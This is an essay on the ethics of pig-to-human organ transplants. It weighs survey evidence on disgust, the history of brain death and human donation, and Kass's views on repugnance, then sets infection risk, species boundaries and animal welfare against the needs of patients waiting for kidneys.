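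*Disgust Sensitivity and Support for Organ Donation* (Mazur and Gormsen, 2020) measured how disgusting 618 Germans found 37 situations unrelated to transplants, such as smelling vomit. This general disgust had a correlation of −0.09 with support for donation, so it accounts for less than 1% of the differences in support. Trust in doctors had a correlation of 0.50, which accounts for 25% of the differences. People with donor cards scored 2.85 for disgust on a five-point scale, compared with 3.00 for people without. These results suggest that somebody who wants more donors should work on trust first, although Mazur and Gormsen write in their subtitle that it is "time to take disgust seriously." The Irish and Welsh results suggest that disgust at organs in particular may well matter more than a general tendency to be disgusted.

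Asking people about their disgust may increase it. O'Carroll's team tried to recruit donors by asking people how much they would regret not signing up. In a trial with 14,509 Scottish adults, those who received no questionnaire were the most likely to have joined the register six months later. The researchers suspected that the questions about disgust and mistrust, which everyone else had answered, had put people off.

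Doherty and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 349 non-donors to different versions of the questionnaire. Those who got the full version rated their intention to donate at 4.43 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.95 for those whose version left out all the questions about feelings. When only the questions about negative feelings were left out, the average was 4.88. That was not a statistically significant increase over the full version, so the experiment doesn't prove that disgust was responsible. But if a few questions can make people more reluctant without telling them anything new, some of their reluctance has little to do with whether donation is right.

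None of this research is about receiving an organ. Ick factor scores show that many people are uneasy about transplants from the dead, but we can't compare Welsh adults' scores with Scottish pupils' dislike of pigs to measure how much more uneasy people are about pig organs.

### Hearts and brain death

On 3 December 1967, the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard transplanted the heart of Denise Darvall, a 25-year-old who had died after a car accident, into Louis Washkansky, a grocer. Washkansky lived for 18 days. According to *‘Dirty pigs’ and the xenotransplantation paradox*, journalists asked him how it felt to have the heart of a woman, or of someone who wasn't Jewish. People now ask similar questions about pig organs. David Bennett, the first person to receive a heart from a gene-edited pig, asked his doctors whether he would oink.

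A heart deteriorates quickly once it stops, so surgeons want to take it from a body whose blood is still circulating. This had been less of a concern with kidneys. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed that doctors should treat patients as dead once their brains had permanently stopped working, even if a ventilator kept their hearts beating. Youngner says the purpose was to make organs easier to obtain and to let doctors turn off ventilators without legal trouble.

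American law accepted that brain-dead patients were dead, but people didn't entirely feel that they were. A brain-dead patient is warm, has a pulse and looks asleep. In 1989 Youngner and his colleagues reported a study of doctors and nurses who worked with such patients. Nearly all of them accepted that the patients were dead, but when the researchers asked why, a third gave answers that implied the patients were still alive, such as that they would die soon whatever anyone did. Some operating staff described turning off the ventilator, after the surgeons had taken the organs, as the patient's second death.

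The Japanese were much slower to accept transplants from brain-dead donors. Juro Wada performed the country's first heart transplant in Sapporo in 1968, and critics questioned whether the donor had been dead and whether the recipient had needed a new heart. Deguchi (1999) says in *Organ Transplantation, Identity, and the Imagined Community* that many Japanese people were appalled at the thought of surgeons cutting up a brain-dead relative whose body was still warm. A 1997 law recognised brain death, but only for transplants. There was no donor under the law until February 1999, and there had been at most eight when Deguchi was writing.

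Japanese critics often compared transplants to cannibalism. LaFleur describes a challenge that the heart specialist Yoshio Watanabe put to members of parliament in 1997. In 1972 a plane carrying a Uruguayan rugby team crashed in the Andes, and the survivors stayed alive by eating the dead. Watanabe asked the members to suppose that doctors among the survivors had cut flesh from the bodies and fed it to the starving. He asked whether that would have been medicine and, if not, how it differed from transplanting a dead person's liver.

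The comparison with cannibalism raises a good question, but it doesn't help the case against transplants as much as Watanabe thought. Many people are horrified that the Andes survivors ate the dead but don't blame them for it. Youngner observes that society tends to forgive starving people who eat human flesh if the dead died naturally and nobody killed them unjustly. If so, the similarity to cannibalism isn't enough to condemn transplants. Whether the donor was already dead matters more, and Watanabe and other Japanese critics also had arguments about that.

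The Japanese reaction was more than a dislike of something unfamiliar. Tomoko Abe, a paediatrician, explained her opposition by referring to the Nazis and to Japanese army doctors who had cut open living Chinese prisoners. Those crimes are a good reason to worry about doctors who see people as material. People in other countries changed their minds without such a long dispute. Lasco mentions that Danes went from opposing organ transplants to accepting them within three decades.

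### What Kass said about cannibalism

The New Atlantis quotes Kass's remark as "a noble form of cannibalism," but LaFleur quotes it as "a sanitized form of cannibalism" and says only that Kass was writing about some medical practices. LaFleur attributes "an ignoble form of cannibalism" to the sociologist Renée Fox, who was attacking a scheme in Pittsburgh. Under that scheme, doctors moved a patient who had chosen to donate organs into the operating room, turned off the ventilator, and let surgeons start removing organs two minutes after the heart stopped.

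"Noble" and "sanitized" suggest rather different attitudes, but Kass's conclusion is clear from *Increasing the Supply of Human Organs* (2007), the transcript of a session of the President's Council on Bioethics. While arguing against paying for organs, he said that society had reluctantly overcome its repugnance at using one person's body for another's health, and he spoke of its "rightly allowing donation and transplantation." He justified this partly by the good it did and especially by the donor's generosity.

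At the same session Kass called schemes like Pittsburgh's "ghoulish." He didn't want the council to endorse them, but despite his own strong repugnance, he also didn't want it to stop the few donors who wouldn't find them distasteful.

### The consistency argument

These reactions suggest an argument against using revulsion to condemn pig organs:

1. Many people have felt revulsion at transplants from dead donors, and some still do.
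2. We don't take this revulsion to show that those transplants are wrong.
3. Revulsion at pig organs is a similar reaction to a similar operation.
4. So, unless there is a morally relevant difference between the two, we shouldn't take it to show that pig transplants are wrong either.

The argument is meant for people who accept transplants from human donors. Someone like Watanabe could reply that disgust at both kinds of transplant is right and that surgeons should stop doing both. That position is consistent, but a great many people would die if surgeons followed it.

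Kass has a better reply, because he treats revulsion only as prima facie evidence. He can say that repugnance at using the dead was good evidence but was outweighed by the lives saved and the generosity of donors, and that no one has yet shown that repugnance at using pigs is outweighed too. This is a fair account of how evidence works. But saving a patient's life counts just as much when the kidney comes from a pig, so the reply depends on generosity. Generosity can't explain why Kass accepts heart valves from pigs, since pigs don't give them out of generosity.

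The legal scholar Richard Epstein made a related complaint, quoted in Gilbert Meilaender's *Gifts of the Body* (2006), that Kass's arguments against selling organs "are so strong that they would preclude gifts as well as sales." Meilaender, a theologian who served on the council with Kass, partly accepts this. He thinks people may overcome their reluctance to cut up the dead for a good purpose, but that it would be "deeply troubling" if they had no reluctance to overcome. In his view, revulsion is a proper part of doing something serious, and a surgeon who feels it can still be right to operate. If that is true of taking organs from corpses, it could also be true of transplanting organs from pigs.

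The comparison also affects how strong the evidence from revulsion can be. If transplants from dead donors are permissible, then disgust is misleading in the case most like a pig kidney transplant. Revulsion at pig organs seems to be stronger and more common, and a defender could say that the extra revulsion is a response to something wrong. But when the Scottish pupils turned from dead strangers to pigs, the concerns they added were mostly about dirt and disease.

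Revulsion at human organ transplants may sometimes have been prejudiced as well as mistaken. In 1999 the British press reported that relatives of a dead man had donated his kidneys on condition that they went to a white patient. Deguchi thinks the idea of part of him living on in someone of another race disgusted the relatives. If so, their disgust depended on their prejudice and had nothing to do with whether the transplant was right.

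### Consent

Unlike pigs, people can agree to donate their organs. If a man agreed to donate his kidney after his death, the surgeons who take it are doing what he asked.

Some human donors never explicitly agreed to donate. Under the Welsh system, surgeons may take organs from people who never registered a decision, as long as their families don't object. Youngner points out that in America, too, many "donors" left no instructions and their families decided for them. Parents can donate the organs of a baby who has died, though the baby could never have consented. If the source of an organ had to consent, all of these transplants would be wrong.

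Consent isn't sufficient either. Meilaender asks whether it would be all right for people to donate their bodies to make soap. Most of us would be uneasy about this even if the donors had consented, because the purpose seems too trivial for a human body. Saving a life isn't trivial, so the example doesn't count against transplants, but it suggests that whether a use of the dead is acceptable depends on its purpose as well as on who agreed to it.

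A dead baby whose parents donate its kidneys is the most useful case to compare with pigs, because neither can consent. The baby's parents loved it, and they decide partly out of respect for it. A company that breeds pigs for their organs has no such relationship with them. More importantly, the baby is already dead, so taking its kidneys can't shorten its life or cause it pain. Consent may seem so important for pigs because the operation kills them.

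Lack of consent doesn't explain the revulsion very well. Hardly anyone finds bacon disgusting because the pig didn't consent. The Scottish pupils could explain their choices in their own words, and the comments Haddow reports about pigs concern filth, disease, cruelty and becoming part pig.

### Killing

A more serious difference is that source pigs are healthy until someone kills them for their organs. In human transplantation, doctors follow the dead-donor rule, under which surgeons may not kill someone by taking their organs. Except with healthy living donors, they also may not take organs from anyone who is still alive, even if that person would survive. Youngner gives the example of a permanently unconscious patient, from whom surgeons won't take even one of two kidneys.

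Pigs are killed for their organs, whereas dead human donors are not. This difference could easily justify treating the two kinds of transplant differently, depending on how much a pig's life matters. But the revulsion would count as moral evidence only if it were a response to the killing.

Haddow's survey gives some reason to doubt that pupils disliked pig organs because they objected to killing pigs. If that were the reason, vegetarians should have been much more opposed than meat-eaters, but 46% of one group and 48% of the other were against using pig organs. This is not conclusive, because some people are vegetarian for their health or religion, and some meat-eaters may object to killing pigs for organs but not for food. In one of Haddow's focus groups, a man who had been a vegan for 30 years called pig organs an "appalling idea" because they exploit animals. If he felt revulsion, it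 may well have been about killing, but it doesn't follow that the pupils who wrote "yuck" felt it for the same reason.

People who don't accept brain death as death believe that surgeons kill human donors too, so for them killing isn't a difference between the two cases. They should find a pig's heart much less objectionable than a human one, unless they think killing a pig is as bad as killing a person.

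### Revulsion and the rules on donation

According to the consistency argument, disgust at transplants from the dead was a mistake that people got over. On a rival reading, people's horror at the thought of doctors cutting up the dead did some good, because it helped to produce rules that made transplants acceptable.

In *Thinking About the Body* (1985), Kass describes talking to medical students just after they had first seen the corpses they would dissect. Many found the work repulsive. One asked, "Did this guy knowingly consent to be dissected?" Another wondered what would happen if the relatives walked in. The repugnance soon faded as the students got busy naming nerves and blood vessels, but Kass thinks their first reactions were sound. He doesn't conclude that they should have refused to dissect. Their revulsion came with good questions, which a medical school can answer by using only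 the bodies of people who agreed.

American law deals with similar worries about transplants. The Uniform Anatomical Gift Act of 1968 let people decide before death whether to donate, and Rubenstein (2019) observes that its name encourages people to think of organs as gifts. A 1984 act banned the sale of organs. The President's Council on Bioethics says these laws were meant to encourage donation while preserving limits on treating the newly dead as "simply natural resources." Youngner adds that the 1984 act kept the doctors who treat a possible donor separate from those who treat the recipient, so that nobody would have a reason to let one patient die for the sake of another.

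It is harder to show that disgust produced these rules, because someone who had never felt disgust at a corpse could still have seen the need for all of them. Many people feared that doctors would let them die for their organs, which is an obvious reason to want safeguards. Legislators also wanted a larger supply, and the Harvard committee redefined death partly to make organs easier to get.

If the revulsion had been a response to missing consent and careless declarations of death, it should also have faded once the rules addressed those problems. Some of it probably did. But the people in the Welsh survey could opt out at any time, and disgust still put some of them off signing up. Nearly fifty years after Barnard's operation, Scottish pupils still thought a dead stranger's organ was weird, and none of the reasons Haddow reports concerned whether the stranger had consented or was really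 dead.

A story that Kass retells from Herodotus suggests that revulsion can be right about one thing and wrong about another. The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, how much money they would take to eat their fathers' bodies, and they said that nothing would persuade them. He then asked the Callatians, who ate their dead, what they would take to burn theirs, and they begged him not to speak of such a thing. Both peoples may have felt responsible for their dead, as Kass points out, but each was horrified by what the other considered respectful. Their horror showed that they cared how people treated a body, but it was no guide to which treatment was wrong.

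On the rival reading, revulsion at pig organs would be a reason to look for safeguards. Some of the rules for human donation have obvious counterparts. Doctors can tell patients exactly where an organ came from, and can let anyone refuse it without losing their place in the queue for a human one. The dead-donor rule has no counterpart, because if surgeons could take organs only from pigs that had died of something else, breeders could no longer supply healthy organs to order, and the practice would more or less end.

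## Testing the revulsion against morally relevant features

People seem to feel more revulsion at pig organs than at organs from dead human donors, so something about the pig probably adds to it. It could be the infections pigs carry, the unnaturalness of the operation, the crossing of a species boundary, or the harm to the animal. The revulsion points to a wrong only if the feature behind it matters morally and is present in the transplants, and if the revulsion gets stronger or weaker as that feature does.

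Researchers have seldom changed one of these features and measured the effect on disgust. Much of the evidence therefore comes from surveys of whether people support these transplants or would accept one, and the answers are only a rough guide to disgust.

### Infection

The risk of infection matters morally on almost any view. A patient may reasonably risk catching a virus from a pig's kidney in return for years off dialysis, but the patient might then pass the virus to strangers, who get no benefit from the transplant.

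The oldest worry is about porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs), viruses in pigs' own DNA. Breeders can rid a herd of most other viruses by selecting uninfected animals and weaning piglets early, but this doesn't work for PERVs because every pig inherits them, in up to 60 copies according to *Neutralizing Antibodies Against the Porcine Endogenous Retroviruses (PERVs)*. Some retroviruses cause tumours or damage the immune system, as HIV does, and PERVs can infect certain human cells in the laboratory.

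So far these pig viruses don't seem to have infected a person. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), a consensus report from the field's international association, found no documented case among transplant recipients, piggery staff, slaughterhouse workers or butchers. But handling pigs or pork is a poor model for living with a pig organ and a suppressed immune system. The number of recipients also limits how reassuring this record can be. If 100 people had received pig organs and none had caught a virus, a risk of nearly 3% per person would still be believable, because at 3% the chance of seeing no infections would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

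Another pig virus has already harmed a patient. The pig whose heart David Bennett received in January 2022 carried porcine cytomegalovirus, a kind of herpesvirus. The team had tested the pig with a nasal swab, which *How Does a Porcine Herpesvirus, PCMV/PRV, Induce a Xenozoonosis* calls a flawed method, partly because the virus typically inflames the noses of young animals. Doctors detected the virus on day 20. The heart worked well until it suddenly failed on day 49, and they withdrew life support on day 60. *Advancing cardiac xenotransplantation* mentions another possible cause, that antibodies Bennett received as treatment may have attacked the pig's cells. He had also been extremely ill before the operation.

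Bennett's death is a reason to screen pigs properly, but it is weak evidence of danger to anyone else. According to *Physiological basis for xenotransplantation from genetically modified pigs to humans*, the virus was active in the pig's heart, but researchers found no sign of it multiplying in Bennett's own organs. The virologist Joachim Denner, in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* (2026), says the virus doesn't infect human cells and seems to harm the recipient indirectly, from inside the transplanted organ. He adds that better tests had been available since 2016.

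Because some other virus might spread, several authors think recipients should have to accept lifelong monitoring, and so give up the usual right to leave a research study. Critics answer that if the danger is great enough to justify this, surgeons may not be ready to do the transplants at all. Denner thinks the dilemma is imaginary because recipients need constant medical care anyway, and those who stopped taking their drugs would lose the organ and die, which would end the risk to others.

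That may be true of hearts, but it isn't true of kidneys. Tim Andrews survived the removal of his pig kidney by going back on dialysis. Someone in his position could stop seeing the transplant team while still carrying a slow-acting virus, so the patient's freedom does conflict with other people's safety, even if the danger turns out to be tiny. Hawthorne and colleagues would tell partners and relatives about the risk of infection without letting them veto the transplant. Regulators have to decide on behalf of strangers, who can't be asked.

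If revulsion tracked infection, cleaner organs should disgust people less, but the evidence suggests that they often don't. In the survey by Meyer and colleagues, people expected to feel badly contaminated by an animal's organ even though the researchers had described every source as healthy. Human donors have passed on hepatitis, rabies and several other infections, and Denner argues that breeders can increasingly supply organs with fewer viruses than many human ones, yet people still greatly prefer human organs. Nearly all slaughterhouse pigs carry the virus that Bennett's pig had, according to *Porcine Cytomegalovirus/Porcine Roseolovirus, Previously Transmitted During Xenotransplantation, Does Not Infect Human 293T*, and shoppers buy pork without disgust, although they do cook it.

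People might instead be reacting to imagined infections. Eisenson and colleagues report that infection from animals remains the leading safety concern of both the public and people with kidney disease, despite the good record on PERVs. But worry about a virus is different from disgust. An experiment could separate the two by telling only half the participants that breeders had inactivated a kidney's viruses, then asking about worry and disgust separately. Even if disgust fell along with worry, it could not have been evidence that Bennett's heart carried a virus, because the heart would have seemed just as repulsive without one.

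### Unnaturalness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras* lists unnaturalness among the five main arguments in the debate about mixing humans and animals. Whether unnaturalness matters morally depends on what people mean by it.

Pig kidney transplants are "unnatural" in the sense that they would never happen without technology, but so are dialysis and spectacles. The word could also mean that the body resists the organ, but the immune system attacks transplanted human kidneys too, and doctors suppress it in both cases. Some people mean that the operation goes against God's plan. That theological claim would matter a great deal if it were true, but the bishop who wrote to Andrews drew the opposite conclusion from his own theology.

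"Unnatural" can also just mean unfamiliar. Reiss (2005) recalls in *Xenotransplantation and the Problem of Boundaries* that the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge once called heart transplants "the final degradation of our Christian way of life." Few people would say so now, although heart transplants are no more natural than they were then.

The revulsion doesn't closely match how unnatural an organ is, either. The Scottish pupils' favourite replacement was a highly artificial one, an organ grown in a laboratory from their own cells. Nearly five times as many pupils put a machine first as put a pig's organ first. These are preferences, and a pupil may have picked the laboratory organ because it seemed safest, but they are hard to reconcile with a general horror of the artificial.

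Gene editing makes a pig's kidney less natural, yet reading about it reassured more Americans than it disturbed. British opponents, however, cited gene editing as their most common objection. Devolder and colleagues also found that ratings for nausea were well below those for unnaturalness, so many people evidently think the operation is somewhat unnatural but feel no nausea.

### Things out of place

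The anthropologist Mary Douglas gave the best-known account of why crossing a boundary bothers people. In *Purity and Danger* (1966), she took up an old definition of dirt as "matter out of place." Shoes aren't dirty in themselves, but it is dirty to put them on the dining table, and food becomes dirty when somebody spills it on a shirt. So what counts as dirt depends on how people sort things. Douglas argued that people condemn whatever is likely to "confuse or contradict cherished classifications."

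In *‘Dirty pigs’ and the xenotransplantation paradox*, Haddow uses this idea to explain the "yuck" at pig organs, arguing that a pig's kidney in a person is animal matter where only human matter belongs. Douglas didn't go this far. *Mary Douglas*, an introduction to her work, points out that she hardly mentioned disgust and never meant her book as an account of emotions. She wanted to know how societies maintain their categories, and she warned against treating public rules as if they developed like one person's spontaneous reactions. Haddow's extension may well be right, but Douglas's studies of ritual don't establish it.

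Leviticus allows people to eat animals that have cloven hooves and chew the cud. A pig has the hooves but doesn't chew the cud, and Douglas argued that this misfit was originally the only reason for calling it unclean, since the text never mentions its habits. The students in Haddow's Islamic focus group gave a different reason, that pigs lie in mud and eat faeces. A pig from a spotless indoor facility should bother people less if their disgust comes from the animal's habits, but not if it comes from how the animal is classified.

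Another of Douglas's ideas may explain why fear of infection is so persistent. A culture can deal with something that doesn't fit its categories by calling it dangerous, which puts the matter "above dispute." A person who dislikes the mixing of species might therefore cite the danger of viruses, and even sincerely believe in it, because that fear is hard to dispute.

Not everyone recoils from things that don't fit, though. Douglas put laughter on the same scale as revulsion and shock, which is consistent with how the Swedish patients with pig cells joked about their tails and grunted at their interviewer.

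Even if revulsion at pig organs tracks the crossing of a boundary, we would still need a reason to think that the boundary matters morally, and Douglas's examples show why the feeling can't supply one. She describes the Havik, a Brahmin group in India, among whom a man could become severely defiled by touching a rope at the same moment as his untouchable servant. That reaction followed the local categories precisely, but it was no evidence that the servant had done anything wrong by picking up the rope.

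Reiss, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, thinks species boundaries help children make sense of the world and that drawing such lines probably helped our ancestors survive. But he lists the line between male and female alongside them, and observes that many people still feel certain jobs are more appropriate for men. A boundary can therefore be useful for sorting the world even if crossing it isn't wrong.

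### The argument from moral confusion

Robert and Baylis, in *Crossing Species Boundaries* (2003), suggested a reason to care about the species boundary that doesn't depend on its being natural. They thought most people believe that humans have full moral status simply because they are human, and that animals matter according to the purposes they serve. A pet, in the example from *A framework for the ethical assessment of chimeric animal research*, matters as its owner's companion. A creature that was part human and part animal would fit neither rule, so nobody would know what they owed it. People might then doubt that being human gives anyone full moral status, and many social institutions rest on that belief.

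Robert and Baylis did not share the belief. They had rejected other objections to mixing species and offered this one only as a sketch, as *Revisiting Inexorable Moral Confusion About the Moral Status of Human–Nonhuman Chimeras* makes clear. The argument predicts that people will become confused and that the confusion will do harm, and it does not use disgust as evidence.

Some philosophers would welcome the confusion about who has rights, because it might make people reconsider how they treat animals. Others could reply that such confusion is dangerous whatever good might come of it. For a patient with a pig's kidney, the worst outcome would be for other people to think of them as less than fully human. Devolder and colleagues investigated whether anyone thinks of these patients this way.

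In their second study, 182 British adults compared the moral value of an ordinary person with that of a person who had received a pig's heart, liver or brain cells. On the scale, 1 meant that the recipient mattered much less, 4 exactly the same, and 7 much more. The average was 4.06 for the heart, 4.04 for the liver and 4.05 for the brain cells. None of these differed significantly from 4, and the answers varied so little that a true average even a tenth of a point below 4 is unlikely for the heart or the liver.

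Participants rated pigs with human parts as mattering slightly more than other pigs on average, although nearly three-quarters said that they mattered exactly as much. The average rating was 4.25 for pigs with a human heart, 4.21 for those with a human liver and 4.66 for those with human brain cells. Participants may have rated pigs with human brain cells higher because they believed those pigs would be cleverer.

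To test that explanation, the researchers in the third study told 330 American adults about rats with implants of human brain tissue, and said the tissue was not expected to change the animals' abilities. Participants gave animals with such implants slightly more moral worth than ordinary ones (4.20), but the same rights (4.01), and thought it equally wrong to harm them (4.01). They were as willing to allow experiments on the altered rats as on normal ones. About three-quarters said that a rat, a pig or a chimpanzee with human brain tissue would be 0% human.

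These results are strong evidence against the prediction of confusion, at least for the mixtures that scientists can now make. They are less conclusive about how people would treat a neighbour with a pig's kidney. Hardly anyone will tell a researcher that a transplant patient matters less than other people, and someone can sincerely believe in a patient's equal worth and still not want to share a cup with them. The study of moral value didn't measure whether people would think a patient dirty, which is what the Turkish liver recipient feared when he imagined neighbours refusing water from his hand.

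One answer in the third study did change a lot. Asked about eating bacon, participants gave an average rating of 5.46 for an ordinary pig and 4.27 for a pig with human brain tissue. They were much more reluctant to eat the second pig, yet believed that such animals had no more rights than others and were no more wrong to harm. The paper suggests that people may simply dislike unnatural food.

Of the features considered so far, the species boundary fits the revulsion best. Meyer's respondents liked animal organs least of all. But people also recoil at organs from dead strangers, so the species boundary can explain only part of the revulsion. Its moral importance is also the hardest to defend.

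### Pork and permanence

Roy, the vegan in Haddow's focus group who found pig organs appalling, asked why people who are willing to eat a pig would not accept part of one in their leg or heart. Cameron, who enjoyed bacon sandwiches, was not enthusiastic about pig organs but agreed it would be illogical for him to refuse one, provided nobody had been cruel to the pig. In a group of computer gamers, one man thought it was even better if the same pig supplied both a heart and bacon.

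*‘Dirty pigs’ and the xenotransplantation paradox* suggests that the difference between eating pork and receiving a pig kidney is that the kidney stays in the body. The body also tries to reject a transplanted organ, which it doesn't do with food.

Permanence alone can't be enough to disgust people, because an organ grown from a pupil's own cells would be just as permanent as a pig's, and it was the most popular choice. Perhaps people can tolerate something from a pig briefly but not for years. Pig insulin fits this idea, since each dose was soon gone. Heart valves made from pig tissue fit it badly, because they stay in the chest for years and some studies found that patients with small pig implants were hardly concerned about them, though other patients with valves did worry about taking on animal qualities. Manufacturers strip the pig's cells out of the valves, so a kidney might trouble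 people because it is alive.

A survey could test whether permanence causes the disgust by describing a pig's kidney that surgeons would remove after a month, when a human one became available. If permanence is the cause, people should find this much less disgusting than a pig's kidney kept for life.

Douglas's idea may explain more. Most people would gladly accept a human kidney if they needed one but would be horrified to eat one. Most people who eat pork will happily eat a pig but would be horrified to receive its kidney. No single rule about what may enter the body, or how long it may stay there, produces both reactions. A rule about categories does, because a pig is food and a human organ belongs in a human body. The bacon result also fits, because a pig with human brain tissue is no longer quite food.

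People may find a pig kidney more revolting than a ham sandwich because the kidney stays in the body, or because they are used to eating pigs. Neither explanation makes the revulsion a good guide to right and wrong. If it is wrong to kill a pig for its kidney, removing the kidney from the patient after a month doesn't make it right. Permanence is a reason to make sure patients understand what they are agreeing to, as with any operation that surgeons can't easily undo. Which animals count as food varies between countries, and someone who grew up where nobody eats pigs may find the sandwich as revolting as the kidney.

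### Harm to animals

Harm to animals is the feature most likely to matter morally. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to make an animal suffer for no good reason, although people disagree about whether a painless death harms a pig and how much benefit to a patient would justify killing it. The transplants also certainly involve this harm, because every pig that supplies a heart or a pair of kidneys dies.

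If revulsion tracked this harm, people who avoid meat for the animals' sake should feel more of it than people who eat meat. The two surveys that compared diets seem to conflict. In Haddow's survey, vegetarian and meat-eating pupils were about equally opposed to pig organs (46% and 48%). In the British survey of adults by Al-Haboubi and colleagues, 26% of vegans supported the transplants, compared with 65% of the whole sample. Among people who ate no meat, 36% were willing to accept a pig's organ, compared with 59% overall.

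Some of the conflict may come from who answered. Vegans tend to be stricter about the use of animals than vegetarians are, and a 12-year-old may be vegetarian only because her parents are. Haddow's comparison may also be imprecise. If one pupil in twenty was vegetarian, the 46% would come from fewer than 80 pupils and could easily be off by ten points. But a gap as wide as the one between British vegans and everyone else would probably have shown up even in a sample that small.

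The surveys also asked different questions. The British vegans were asked whether the transplants should be allowed, which invites a judgment about policy. The pupils were asked to choose among imaginary replacements for their own failing organs, which probably made them think more about their bodies than about the pig.

Diet made no difference to the total opposed to pig organs, but the vegetarian pupils may have objected out of concern for the pigs, and the meat-eaters because pigs seemed filthy. When Cameron turned out to be unenthusiastic too, Roy said they had found common ground "probably for totally different reasons." If that happened across the survey, concern for animals still made some pupils more likely to oppose pig organs.

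Diet is a poor measure of concern for animals when people avoid only pork. In the British survey, 24% of those who didn't eat pork would accept a pig's organ, an even smaller share than among people who ate no meat. Many of those avoiding pork were presumably following a religious rule. Of the 27 pupils in Haddow's survey who said they were Muslim, 15 were against pig organs. That share is not much higher than among meat-eaters, and the difference could easily be chance in so small a group.

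Neither survey reports how disgusted vegetarians and vegans were. In the third study by Devolder and colleagues, people who felt grossed out by rats with human brain tissue also tended to oppose the research, so opposition may be usable as a proxy for disgust. But vegans have an obvious reason to oppose pig organs even if they aren't disgusted. In the same team's first study, the statement about harm to animals was the only one people agreed with on average, but they denied feeling nauseated, so recognising the harm is not enough to disgust most people.

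Researchers could get better evidence by telling people different things about the same kidney. They could say that the pig had lived outdoors and died painlessly, or that it had suffered badly, and then ask how disgusting the transplant seemed. If the answers differed, the disgust would be responding to something that matters morally. If the pig's suffering made people angry or sad without making the kidney any more revolting, their objection to the suffering would be no weaker, but it would not come from disgust.

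The table gives the results for each feature. An asterisk marks evidence about opposition, willingness or preference, which may not reflect disgust.

| Feature | Does it matter morally? | Is it present? | Does the reaction rise and fall with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | Yes, especially for third parties | Yes, though no spread to others is known | Not closely; animal organs seem tainted even when described as healthy |
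| Unnaturalness | Not by itself | Yes, as in dialysis | Poorly; pupils liked laboratory-grown organs best* |
| Species boundary | Doubtful | Yes | Partly; animal organs repel people more, but human ones can too |
| Confusion about moral status | Yes, if it led to mistreatment | Little sign of it | Untested |
| Permanence | Mainly as a reason for careful consent | Yes | Not on its own; laboratory-grown organs would be permanent too* |
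| Harm to animals | Yes | Yes | Unclear; British vegans were much more opposed*, Scottish vegetarians were not* |

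## Weighing revulsion against the reduction of suffering

People who aren't sure whether pig organ transplants are wrong still have to decide whether to allow them. They have to weigh any evidence revulsion provides along with the needs of patients who lack an organ and the treatment of the pigs that breeders raise and kill to supply one.

### What patients stand to gain

In April 2026, 97,059 Americans were waiting for a kidney, according to the American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure United States* (2026). American surgeons had performed 28,378 kidney transplants the year before. In Britain, 7,203 people were waiting for a kidney in August 2026, and about 300 die waiting each year, according to Kidney Care UK's *Kidney transplant patients will now get double matched blood*. The British list for all organs grew by nearly a third in four years, from 6,260 people to 8,280, while annual transplants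 rose only from 4,353 to 4,602 (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data*, 2026).

Waiting-list deaths understate the harm from the organ shortage, because hospitals also remove people who become too ill for surgery. In *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Lentine, Smith and colleagues count 3,743 American adults who died on the kidney list in 2024 and another 4,901 who were removed because they were too sick, a total of about 24 people a day. For all organs in Britain in 2024/25, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary of donor and transplant activity* reports that 463 people died waiting and 911 were removed, mostly because their health had worsened. It adds that many of those removed probably died soon afterwards.

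Kidney patients survive longer after a transplant than on dialysis, but this is partly because doctors choose younger and healthier people for transplants. *The ERA Registry Annual Report 2023* (Hoekstra, Boenink and colleagues, 2026) found that 41% of European patients who started dialysis between 2014 and 2018 were alive five years later, compared with 84% of people who received a first kidney from a deceased donor and 94% of people who received one from a living donor. Age doesn't explain the whole gap, since five-year survival among patients aged 75 or over was 25% on dialysis and 58% after a transplant. Differences in health may explain much of the rest.

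American death rates support the same conclusion. According to NIDDK's *Kidney Disease Statistics for the United States*, the adjusted annual death rate in 2021 was about 188 per 1,000 for dialysis patients and 74 per 1,000 for transplant recipients. Lentine and colleagues give a rate of only 62 per 1,000 for people on the waiting list that year. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the list loses people who become very sick and includes some who haven't started dialysis. Still, a patient healthy enough to join the list probably gains fewer years from a transplant than the gap between 188 and 74 suggests.

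Dialysis is also a hard way to live. Many patients spend several hours attached to a machine three times a week, and *Research Progress and Critical Challenges of Bioartificial Kidneys in Renal Replacement Therapy* reports depression in 10% to 45% of people on haemodialysis. The range is wide, probably because researchers measured different things, but even the lowest figure amounts to one in ten patients.

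The benefit of a pig's kidney is measured against the patient's best alternative. So far it has added months, and nobody has lived with one for much more than a year. By contrast, 64% of people who received deceased-donor kidneys from the group with the worst quality scores were alive with the kidney still working five years later. Yet in 2024, American hospitals left unused about 70% of the recovered kidneys in that group and 29% of all recovered kidneys. Some were surely too damaged to help anyone, but if many were usable, some patients could avoid both dialysis and a pig's kidney.

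In *Existing Ethical Tensions in Xenotransplantation* (2022), Johnson argued for using more imperfect human kidneys, preventing kidney disease, and adopting laws that presume consent to donation. All of these would help, but they are not easy to bring about. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that the American supply of kidneys from deceased donors fell in 2025 for the first time in more than a decade. Thousands of people had left donor registries amid reports of surgical teams removing organs from donors who still showed signs of life.

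### What happens to the pigs

Breeders have to keep source pigs free of infection, and Johnson describes what this can involve. Vets deliver the piglets by caesarean section so that they don't catch anything from the sow, and breeders wean them early or foster them. The pigs then spend their lives indoors. Staff repeatedly take blood and tissue, which means restraining or anaesthetising a large animal that strongly resists restraint and is hard to train for the procedure. The pens must be easy to clean, so they contain little to root in and no mud. Some pigs may have to live alone, and contact with people may be limited because humans can give pigs influenza.

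Johnson relies heavily on guidelines and a 1996 report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, so this describes what infection control seems to require more than how any particular company keeps its pigs. Conditions could be better. For instance, pigs that are free of the same germs could live in groups and be given washable objects to keep them occupied. But no design that keeps out soil and outside animals will let pigs live much as they do when they have the choice.

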